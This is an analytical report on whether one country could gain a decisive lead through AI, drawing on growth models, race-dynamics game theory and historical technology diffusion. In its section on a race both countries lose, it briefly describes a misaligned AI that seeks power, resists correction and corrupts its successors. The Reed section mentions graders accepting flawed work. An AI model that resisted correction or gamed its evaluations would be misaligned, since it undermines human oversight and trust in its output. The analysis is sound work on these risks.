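Forethought lists reasons to think that copying is hard to stop. A graph in OpenAI's announcement of o1, showing how performance rose with computing power, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also distil any model that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. Kokotajlo, however, expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions will still work at human speed. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States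 despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo also thought that a leading company could live on investors' money for years without selling its best technology.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do the research, no human will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to bribe or hire away and no way to place a human spy among the researchers. This might be true of a company that kept its best systems to itself. But customers can learn from the systems a company sells, and American companies that compete for customers have strong reasons to sell.

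There is some historical support for both sides. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got around them. Kokotajlo thinks that whole economies leak more than AI projects do. He later decided that his main argument had failed, because a strong automatic force works against decisive advantage when many projects share in the progress. He still thought such an advantage was possible.

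The second thing to add is compute. Ord discusses an equation that economists have adapted from models of ordinary research:

A′ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

In this version, A is the efficiency of the AI, C is the compute devoted to research, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The number of AI researchers is C multiplied by A. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is higher the faster new ideas get harder to find.

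If λ is a half, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute improves about a third as fast from any given level. Progress that took the leader one year takes the follower more than three, so the lag grows. A follower with more compute than the leader would catch up and pass it. This is why Anthropic considers chips so important. Copying limits the effect, though, because a follower that copies the leader's advances within a month is at most a month behind, however few chips it has.

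Diminishing returns bring the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's back towards one. If β is large enough that the speed of improvement rises only with the square root of A, capability grows as the square of time. A leader that started six months before an equally equipped follower is then four times as capable one year after its own start, 1.23 times after five years and 1.11 times after ten. With a tenth of the compute, and λ again at a half, the follower would settle at about a tenth of the leader's level, a large but stable gap. The gap would close completely if both countries reached the same ceiling on what AI can do. Ord warns that they might not, because an AI's progress could stall at a level that depended on its starting design.

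### What is known about the returns to AI research

In the equation above, growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord shows that this condition is not enough to produce the vertical take-off described in many discussions. Each AI needs time to build the next one, and Ord calls this the generation time. Capability can reach infinity on a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is.

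In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers make the next doubling take one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. After four years, infinitely many doublings have occurred. Ord thinks generation times will stop falling well before zero, because designing a new way of making chips takes decades and designing a better training run takes months. He expects growth to speed up from the human pace to a much faster machine pace, hold there for a while, and then level off.

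This is less reassuring for the follower than it sounds, because a plain tenfold speed-up is enough to produce a ratio of 7,776 in the lag model. Ord notes that such a speed-up would pack ten years of progress into each year. He lists the widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

Ord argues that measurements can't settle whether an explosion is coming, because that depends on the returns at every future level of capability and researchers can only measure the returns so far. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in that way, it would look like the start of a run to infinity but never reach it. The measurements are also noisy, and small differences near the borderline lead to completely different futures. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, and he wants companies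 to report their generation times.

Existing estimates are for a speed-up rather than an explosion without limit. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, uses figures that Eth and Davidson published through Forethought in 2025. By these figures, software improvements have recently doubled AI's effective compute about every six months, and automating AI research would make the doubling three to six times faster. The ratio of the leader's effective compute to that of a rival six months behind would then rise from 2 to between 8 and 64. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage reproduced in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a best guess of three to five years of progress in the first year after full automation, and a 10% to 20% chance of much larger explosions. His best guess would make the ratio between 8 and 32.

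AI companies have partly automated AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of this work to AI systems and works faster as a result. It says that AI cannot yet design its successor entirely by itself, and that this outcome is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, acknowledges that AI is already transforming engineering and research jobs but predicts no fast takeoff.

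### Thorstad's and Reed's objections

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. They name the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* and Reed's essay as perhaps the strongest works against it.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) summarises critics, including Thorstad, who think that the case for an explosion often rests on poorly supported premises. Some of these premises are about growth that keeps accelerating, and they concern f, the rule for improvement. Others are about what intelligence would achieve in practice. These would matter even if the ratio did reach 7,776, because a country with a far more intelligent AI would still have to get practical results from it.

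Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have little for their models to practise on. The internet is full of computer code, which gives models direct examples of programming work. For most other work it has only descriptions and advice, and training a model on those is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He doubts that any AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. More efficient learning would not help, he says, if the relevant data doesn't exist.

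Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap either, because automated researchers could not tell whether their simulated results were any good. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. An isolated data centre would therefore produce what he calls a Goodhart singularity, in which its scores would soar while its abilities outside the laboratory lagged behind. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

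If Reed is right, a lead in AI would depend on using the technology widely and collecting data from that use. The lead would build up in public over years, and a country with many factories might gain more from wide use than one with slightly better models. His argument is weakest for tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reed himself makes an exception for coding, and breaking into computer systems resembles coding more than it resembles running a company, since an AI could practise it inside a data centre. A leader might therefore gain a sudden advantage in cyberattacks, one of Wang's two routes to domination, without gaining one in drones.

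### Four thousand simulated races

Sytsma has tried to combine copying, compute, investment and self-improvement in one model. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, adoption, hardware and capital. The leader starts three to 24 months ahead. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years each time and drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges.

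The follower tended to catch up in about 20% of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. The remaining runs counted as divergent, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how many runs converged.

Sytsma doesn't present these shares as forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. One quantity in the model determines whether a lead in AI quality tends by itself to shrink, because others copy it, or to grow, because better AI improves faster. He let it range from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the start in more than 60% of the draws. The breakdown by cause is more informative. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82,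 about one in eighteen, ended that way, nearly always because the leader spent its extra income on hardware that the follower could not match.

The two groups also differ in what the country behind can do. In Sytsma's model, once the leader was five times richer, the follower could restrict the leader's access to compute and slow its progress. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 12% of the runs with self-improving AI and in 93% of the runs without it. The model assumes that AI can do any human job and that its owners can control it, and it leaves out alliances.

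### How the fear of losing makes teams less careful

Whether owners can control what they build may depend on how much they fear losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's care, and otherwise causes a disaster.

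A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won would put him close to e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the level of care that no team would want to change, given what the others are doing.

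Each team weighs two things when it considers cutting its care slightly. It becomes more likely to win, which is worth more the worse losing would be, and its AI becomes more dangerous if it does win. Higher enmity tips the balance towards cutting. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, which makes capability fairly important compared with cutting corners:

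| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Warnings that losing would be catastrophic can make a catastrophe more likely if the people building AI believe them. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

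In the model, teams are always safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself, because no team can see that it is behind or that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues think this is less far-fetched than it sounds, since developers may know their resources well without knowing how hard AI is to build. At the highest enmity, keeping capabilities private is also safer than publishing them. But publishing can be safer when enmity is low, meaning teams don't much mind a rival winning, and cutting corners matters more than skill. With two teams, e at 0.2 and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if they all know everyone's.

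When everyone's capability is public, the winner's care equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic argues in its paper on 2028. But the lead in the formula is over the nearest rival, which for an American company may be another American company.

In this very simple model, the teams choose their level of care once and the first AI decides the whole outcome, so the model assumes a decisive advantage instead of testing for one. Armstrong and colleagues didn't fit it to any data. It is useful for showing whether fear and a close race make teams more or less careful, but its percentages should not be read as estimates.

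### A race that both countries lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. Rendall and colleagues list this kind of shared disaster as the third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. A state that got superintelligence first and kept it under control might dominate the others. If the state lost control, the superintelligence could end up in charge of every country, including the one that built it, and the countries behind in the race would gain nothing from having been more careful.

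Loss of control would start with an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Such a system might seek power and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder to manage. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every successor it helped to build, and that faster research leaves society less time to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. This doesn't prove that the first superintelligence would escape control, but it does mean that a country's chance of winning is its chance of arriving first multiplied by its chance of keeping control. Hurrying makes a country more likely to arrive first but less likely to keep control.

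Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how this changes the choice that the two countries face. They describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both countries get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, but the example can still illustrate the effect of a risk of losing control. Suppose any race has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, which is worth 0 to both countries. Racing alone is then worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a rival who races is worth 1.4, still more than the 0 from holding back. Each country would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and race if it didn't.

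Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a reply from supporters of racing. Safety researchers may need the most capable models, to study and to use as assistants, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both planned to rely on AI for some of this work. If so, slowing down would also delay safety research. That is a reason for a country to use a lead for safety research once it has one, but this helps only if the lead lasts long enough to finish the research. If a follower can copy the leader's models in a month, the leader has about a month to do it.

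Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that neither government faces one, partly because each can influence what the other does. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign yet of a Chinese race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing.

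## Historical cases: steam, electricity and computers

Forethought and Kokotajlo both use the Industrial Revolution to argue that an AI leader could pull away from everyone else. Britain did pull away, but scholars disagree about whether it did so by inventing the new machines or by using them more widely than its rivals. Jeffrey Ding's thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), tests both explanations on three periods in which a new economic leader rose or seemed about to. Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, turned the thesis into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in 2024.

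He asks a narrower question than his titles suggest, which is how one country overtakes another in productivity. He measures productivity in several ways, including output per hour, GDP per head and total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital). He expects military and political power to follow from economic leadership, but does not study conquest.

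### Two theories of how technology shifts power

The older explanation is the leading-sector theory. A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in Britain. In this theory, the country that makes the breakthroughs keeps most of the industry, collects monopoly profits and overtakes its rivals while the industry is still young. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarised the historical pattern as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

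Ding argues instead that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy. He listed four differences between the theories in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology shifts power | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
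| What the winner does better | Inventing it, or selling it first | Getting it into use everywhere |
| Where growth appears | In one or two industries | Across most of the economy |
| Skills the winner needs | Brilliant inventors, and ways to stop their ideas leaking | Many competent engineers of average ability |

Most American warnings about China follow the leading-sector theory without naming it, because they focus on who has the best models and whether secrets leak. One harm in Anthropic's bleaker scenario for 2028 fits the diffusion theory better. In that scenario, Beijing gains ground with slightly weaker models because Chinese factories and ministries adopt them faster.

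### Britain, 1780 to 1840

*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, explains that British industrial output and productivity began to rise steeply only decades after the invention of machines such as the spinning jenny and the water frame. This timing doesn't fit well with the leading-sector account, in which Britain invented those machines, dominated the cotton trade and grew rich on it.

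Ding attributes Britain's lead to iron machinery, which spread slowly into many trades. He argues that Britain had more people than France or the Netherlands who understood practical mechanics and could install and adapt such machines. Many of them learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes, not at universities. Ding says Britain's coal does not explain why the Dutch made less use of the machines, because the Netherlands could also buy coal cheaply by the time iron machinery took off.

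Ding argues that the steam engine spread too slowly to contribute much to Britain's rise before 1840. James Watt's engine was an early British invention, but a country that lacked it for a few decades would have lost little productivity in that time.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

Germany is the best example of a country that won a leading sector without winning the larger contest. The synthetic dye industry was the most science-based of its time, and on the eve of the First World War German companies made about 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. Murmann (2002) traced how German chemists and dye companies strengthened one another between 1857 and 1914, with each success making the next more likely. Germany's early lead grew and lasted for decades.

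But Germany's lead in chemicals stayed largely within that industry. American students went to Germany for doctorates in chemistry, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American colleges turned industrial chemistry into a general discipline, chemical engineering. Its graduates learned processes such as crystallisation that they could use in oil refining and food preservation as well as in dyes. The United States passed Britain in total factor productivity before 1914, but Germany did not.

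Ding attributes the American success mainly to machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and to interchangeable parts, which are made precisely enough to fit any product of the same model. Gun makers and sewing machine makers could use the same methods. Electricity came too late to explain much of the American success. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and about 25 per cent in 1909.

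The date when Britain lost its lead also depends on the measure. American manufacturers already produced more per worker than British ones in the early 1800s, when Britain led on every other measure that Ding examined.

### Why the dynamo took fifty years

Ding's theory depends on long delays, and the best-documented one involves the dynamo, or electric generator. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* describes the kind of factory that electricity had to replace. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

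Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883, and for years they put a large motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. In the next stage, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's own plant in Schenectady had 43 motors and still needed about a mile of shafting. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work only when each machine had its own motor.

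Devine's figures show how little the early stages achieved:

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but factories were getting less output from each dollar of equipment than at any earlier date in the table. Output per hour then rose by 72 per cent in ten years, after rising by 87 per cent in the previous forty. This faster growth began about four decades after the first factory motors, which is Ding's figure, and five decades after the first direct-current generators of about 1870.

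David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mostly to old factories that were not worth scrapping until they wore out. Cheap power from large regional utilities also became available only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave companies a reason to build new single-storey plants. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which is the broad pattern Ding's theory requires. But electricity was not the only cause. The United States had cut off mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

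When a new technology takes a long time to spread, the countries behind have time to catch up. Japan borrowed its electrical technology from abroad, and by 1930 its factories had moved to electric power more completely than American ones. Small Japanese match factories survived a price war with a Swedish trust by running German-designed machines on small electric motors. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as their American competitors. David and Wright think followers move faster because they can avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

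Britain's catching up in electricity did not close its productivity gap with the United States. Total factor productivity grew by 1.9 per cent a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, compared with 5.3 per cent a year in American manufacturing in the 1920s. One likely reason is that American high schools had produced many workers who could read instructions, do arithmetic and learn new routines quickly. This supports Ding's emphasis on widely shared skills. It also means that counting the factories that have a technology can overstate how much they gain from it.

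### Japan, 1960 to 2000

*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese companies did dominate important parts of those industries. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should then have overtaken the United States, but it did not.

Japan never overtook the United States as the leading economy. Ding found that computers spread further and faster through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and that the gap widened in the 1990s. American universities had trained a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists. The American gain also took time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity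 boomed in the following decade.

The computer case is most like the present argument about AI, because Japan, the challenger, was winning in the industries that experts considered decisive. Policymakers in Washington who counted memory chips in 1985 were measuring a real advantage, but they could learn little from it about the next fifteen years.

### What three chosen cases can prove

Ding chose two periods that had both a technological revolution and a new economic leader, because he wanted to trace how one led to the other. He added Japan as a case in which the expected change never came. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often technological revolutions produce new leaders, and Ding does not try to estimate that. He does argue that they were a hard test of his own theory, because scholars had long treated all three periods as good examples of the leading-sector theory.

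The cases are strongest as evidence that dominating a new industry isn't enough to make a country the economic leader, since Germany and Japan both did so and neither became the leader. They are much weaker evidence that diffusion makes a country the leader. Ding admits in a footnote that countless things can explain why a change of leader failed to happen, so the spread of computers in America is consistent with his account of Japan but doesn't establish it. Britain's electrified factories of the 1930s are evidence that a country can spread a general-purpose technology widely and still remain behind.

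Ding also lists iron and steam power both as candidates for leading sectors in the first period and as candidates for general-purpose technologies. The two theories then differ on how iron helped Britain, which is harder to establish than whether it did. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have become so long that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

Ding limits his conclusions to great powers at the technological frontier during a technological revolution. He left out the Cold War because the Soviet Union led in none of the technologies he was comparing, so that case could not help him choose between the theories. He warns that the institutions that help a country catch up may differ from those that help it pull ahead. China is doing some of both in AI, so his lessons are harder to apply there.

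### The 2025 roundtable

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Asia Policy*, collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. All the reviewers admired the book, but three raised objections that matter for AI.

Drezner accepts the history but doubts that anyone can use it. He argues that historians can recognise a general-purpose technology afterwards, but a government has to bet on one in advance, and green energy might turn out to matter more than AI. If the results take decades, few politicians will wait for them. He also says the theory ignores politics, although new technology always creates losers who may resist it. Ding replied that researchers can identify likely general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many different fields of patents use a technology's vocabulary. He thinks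 scholars can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. On politicians' patience, he pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises chipmaking. He called its science and engineering training a long-term investment in the skills that AI needs, provided that the government carries it out in full. He said that applying his findings beyond that was the policymakers' job.

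Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, ask which education systems work best, since Ding identifies the good ones partly by their results. They also point out that governments sometimes block diffusion on purpose, and that a country may depend on foreign platforms, standards and suppliers to use a technology. Ding agreed that he had not specified the ideal institutions. He suggested that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills, and that diffusion has weak political support because its benefits are spread thinly over many groups. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a harder problem for his theory now than it was for steam, because users may now rent a technology by the hour from a company that a rival government could order to cut them off, while a British mill owner in 1820 did not rent his engine this way.

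David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, whatever it did with computers, because its population was too small. Kang puts it at about a third of the American population, so Japanese people would have had to be three times as rich as Americans for the economies to match. Ding pointed out that the proportion was actually about half, but even then they would have had to be twice as rich. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the United States.

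Ding answered that he had set out to explain productivity, and that a large poor population consumes much of what it produces, leaving less for power abroad. He also said that Japan's challenge was serious, because in the early 1990s its GDP per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total GDP about 71 per cent. Those two figures cannot be on the same basis, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 per cent of American GDP per head would give it about 43 per cent of the total. The 71 per cent figure almost certainly comes from converting Japan's output at the exchange rates of the mid-1990s, when the yen was exceptionally strong.

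Kang therefore has the stronger argument about Japan, which weakens the historical case that looks most useful for thinking about China. He is less convincing on how easily China could catch up. A country with a quarter of American productivity would have less to spare for research and weapons than one with the same GDP and fewer people to support. By Ding's figures, China's GDP is about 65 per cent of America's, and the productivity gap is wider.

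### Whether AI could spread itself

Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its diffusion. This is the most serious challenge to Ding's use of history, since a dynamo could not redesign a factory, but his reply in the roundtable does not address it.

The reasons the dynamo was adopted slowly help in judging how quickly AI might spread. There was a shortage of people who knew how to use the technology, but AI may be very different here because a capable system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach the staff to use it. The cost of abandoning equipment that still worked also slowed adoption. Using AI for office work on existing computers requires little such replacement, while using it in a factory or power station requires a great deal. Adoption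 also depended on cheap supply, which required large central stations for electricity and requires data centres for AI. Learning by trial and error how to organise work around the new technology took longest, and AI could speed that up only as far as managers, employees and regulators let it.

In the ECIPE interview, Ding conceded that delays have shrunk a little, but said people had also expected computers to spread quickly because they needed little new infrastructure. He distinguishes casual use from intensive use that changes how an organisation works, and he dismisses some Chinese hospitals' announcements about DeepSeek as publicity stunts. He dates the current kind of AI from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet entered an image recognition contest. In 2025 he expected no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest.

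His forecast can be checked, but fast diffusion would not confirm the leading-sector theory. If AI can do the skilled work of installing itself, a broad base of engineers matters less and access to compute matters more, and the country that uses AI most widely could still gain the most. Fast diffusion would also help followers, provided they can get the models and chips, but it would remove the long grace period that Japan and Britain had with electricity.

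### What losing meant for Britain and Japan

Britain had lost its economic leadership to the United States by 1914, but its economy kept growing. Its total factor productivity rose by 0.70 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, faster than the 0.45 per cent of 1873 to 1913. It fell behind because the United States improved faster still. Other factors, including lost export markets and an overvalued pound in the 1920s, contributed to this relative decline, so falling behind in technology explains only part of it.

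No country conquered Britain after it lost its lead. Britain continued to govern itself, fought on the winning side in two world wars and was still a great power in 1939. But it did lose freedom of action. In 1956 the United States made Britain abandon its invasion of Egypt by refusing financial support while the pound was under pressure. This serious humiliation happened about four decades after Britain lost its lead, and it did not change British institutions.

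Japan's loss was mostly forgone growth. By Kang's figures, its inflation-adjusted GDP rose from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019, or just under 1 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion, almost the size of China's economy in 2019. A country that grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3 is about a quarter poorer after thirty years than it would have been. Kang blames Japan's refusal to reform its economy more than its slow adoption of computers, and describes a country fairly comfortable with where it is. One commentator he quotes found "stasis, lethargy, and fatalism" there, along with a pleasant way of life.

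Both countries lost to the United States, which was Britain's ally in both world wars and had been Japan's since the 1950s, so their experience is weak evidence about losing to a hostile power. Ding's method also leaves out countries that suffered much more. Japan industrialised after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and passed China and Russia, but Ding excluded the case because neither China nor Russia was the world's leading economy. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan, then defeated Russia ten years later. China lost despite having advanced weapons, including two German-built battleships, each much heavier than any ship in the Japanese navy.

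## Statistics on how technologies and AI spread between countries

Studying countries other than Britain, Germany and Japan might lead to a different conclusion. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by measuring how dozens of technologies spread through more than a hundred countries over two centuries. For each technology and country, they estimate the adoption lag and the intensity of use, because how early a country gets a technology doesn't determine how heavily it uses it.

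### How to estimate a lag and an intensity

Historical records often give yearly totals, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones, but rarely a reliable date for when a technology arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) inferred the date from the totals. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first, because it starts from almost nothing, and then growth slows. If use is still growing fast in one country after growth has slowed in another, the technology probably arrived later in the first country.

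Suppose inventors built the first machine of some kind in 1890, and in every country the number of these machines per unit of GDP rises in proportion to the years since the first one arrived there.

| | Machines in 1950 | Machines in 1960 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Country B | 5 | 10 | 100% |

Country A's total grew by a fifth in the ten years after 1950, so those ten years were a fifth of the time the machines had already been there. They had arrived 50 years earlier, in 1900. Country B's total doubled, so its machines had been there for only ten years and arrived in 1940. The lags are 10 years for A and 50 for B.

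Intensity is the rate at which a country adds machines once it has started using them. Country A adds one a year and country B adds one every two years, so B's intensity is 50% of A's. In 1950, B had a tenth as many machines as A. If B had started later but then used the machines as intensively as A, it would have 71% as many by 2040, and the gap would still be shrinking. At half the intensity, B would have 36% as many by 2040 and could never have more than half as many, no matter how much time passed.

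Comin and Hobijn use more complicated curves. They first adjust for each country's income, since richer countries buy more of everything, and they take the general shape of each curve from American data before fitting it to other countries.

### Arriving late

Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For steam and motor ships, they counted the years from 1788, when the first American steamboat patent was issued. They estimate that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan started later than Argentina but ended up with more shipping relative to its economy.

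Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of their 1,278 estimates. The rest were unusable, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag in the estimates they kept was 47 years, and the published version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), gives 45. Lags have been shrinking for two centuries, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

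In Comin and Hobijn's model, each year of delay makes a country about 2% poorer than the leader, because new technology raises income by roughly that much each year. A country thirty years behind in every technology would be about 45% poorer. They compared these predictions with actual incomes and concluded that lags explain at least a quarter of the income differences between countries, and much more of the differences among rich countries.

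By the same rule, a country that was always six months behind in technology would be about 1% poorer than the leader. If AI made all technology improve ten times faster, the same lag would make the country about 10% poorer. That would be a serious loss, though far from domination, and it would stay at 10% as long as the lag stayed at six months.

### Using it less

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimated intensity as well as lags. They compared a group of Western countries, in which they included Japan, with the rest of the world. Their trend lines give these values for technologies invented at the beginning and end of the period:

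| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Typical lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with Western countries | 55% | 24% |

The difference in arrival times fell from 42 years to about three and a half, while the difference in use roughly doubled on this measure. Individual technologies vary a lot around the trend in intensity of use, and outside the West that trend accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

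Comin and Mestieri calculated how these trends would affect incomes. In 1820 the average Western country was 1.9 times as rich per person as the average country elsewhere, and in 2000 it was 7.2 times as rich. Their model, which combines differences in lags and intensity, reproduces about three quarters of that widening. Late arrival accounts for about half of the widening in the model in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounts for all of it in the twentieth. If intensity had stayed at its early level, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

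Poverty might cause shallow use of technology, rather than shallow use causing poverty. Comin and Mestieri adjusted for income to allow for this. When they let demand for technology rise faster than income, the gap in use still widened, though a little more slowly. They did not try to explain why it widened.

### How this changes what losing would mean

These results are a reason to worry less about a country getting a technology a little late and more about it using the technology badly. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that gets each new model a year late but uses it in every factory and hospital would do better than a rival that gets it first and leaves it in the laboratory.

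These findings may not apply to the AI race. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had adopted widely, so their sample leaves out nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft and other technologies that their owners kept to themselves. It therefore can't show how fast a technology spreads when a government is trying to stop it. None of the 25 technologies could improve itself. The comparison is also mostly between rich and poor countries, while the United States and China both build advanced AI.

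Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) updated the figures in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. They added electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network, and found that the average lag is 41 years and that poorer countries use technologies 53% as intensively as rich ones. They also found that the gap in use has begun to close, with poorer countries using 4G networks 135% as intensively as rich ones.

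That reversal is weaker than it looks because it depends entirely on the three mobile networks, which Fink and colleagues measured by how many people live within reach of a signal. By that measure, someone who lives near a mast but can't afford a phone counts the same as someone who works online all day.

The measured lag also depends heavily on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives it an average lag of 37 years. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) dates generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and reports that it had users in virtually every country within days. If counted from 2012, the date Ding uses for the current kind of AI, the lag would be about ten years. Either way, the lag to first use doesn't measure how many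 people use AI or what they do with it.

### Ding's test of skills

Ding argues that a broad supply of ordinary engineers leads countries to use a technology deeply, and his book tests this with statistics as well as historical cases. He estimated how many universities in each country taught software engineering to a good standard, and compared this with computerisation, measured by the share of households that had a computer. His main sample was 19 advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020, and he ran further checks on larger groups of countries. Countries with a wider base of software engineering education computerised more.

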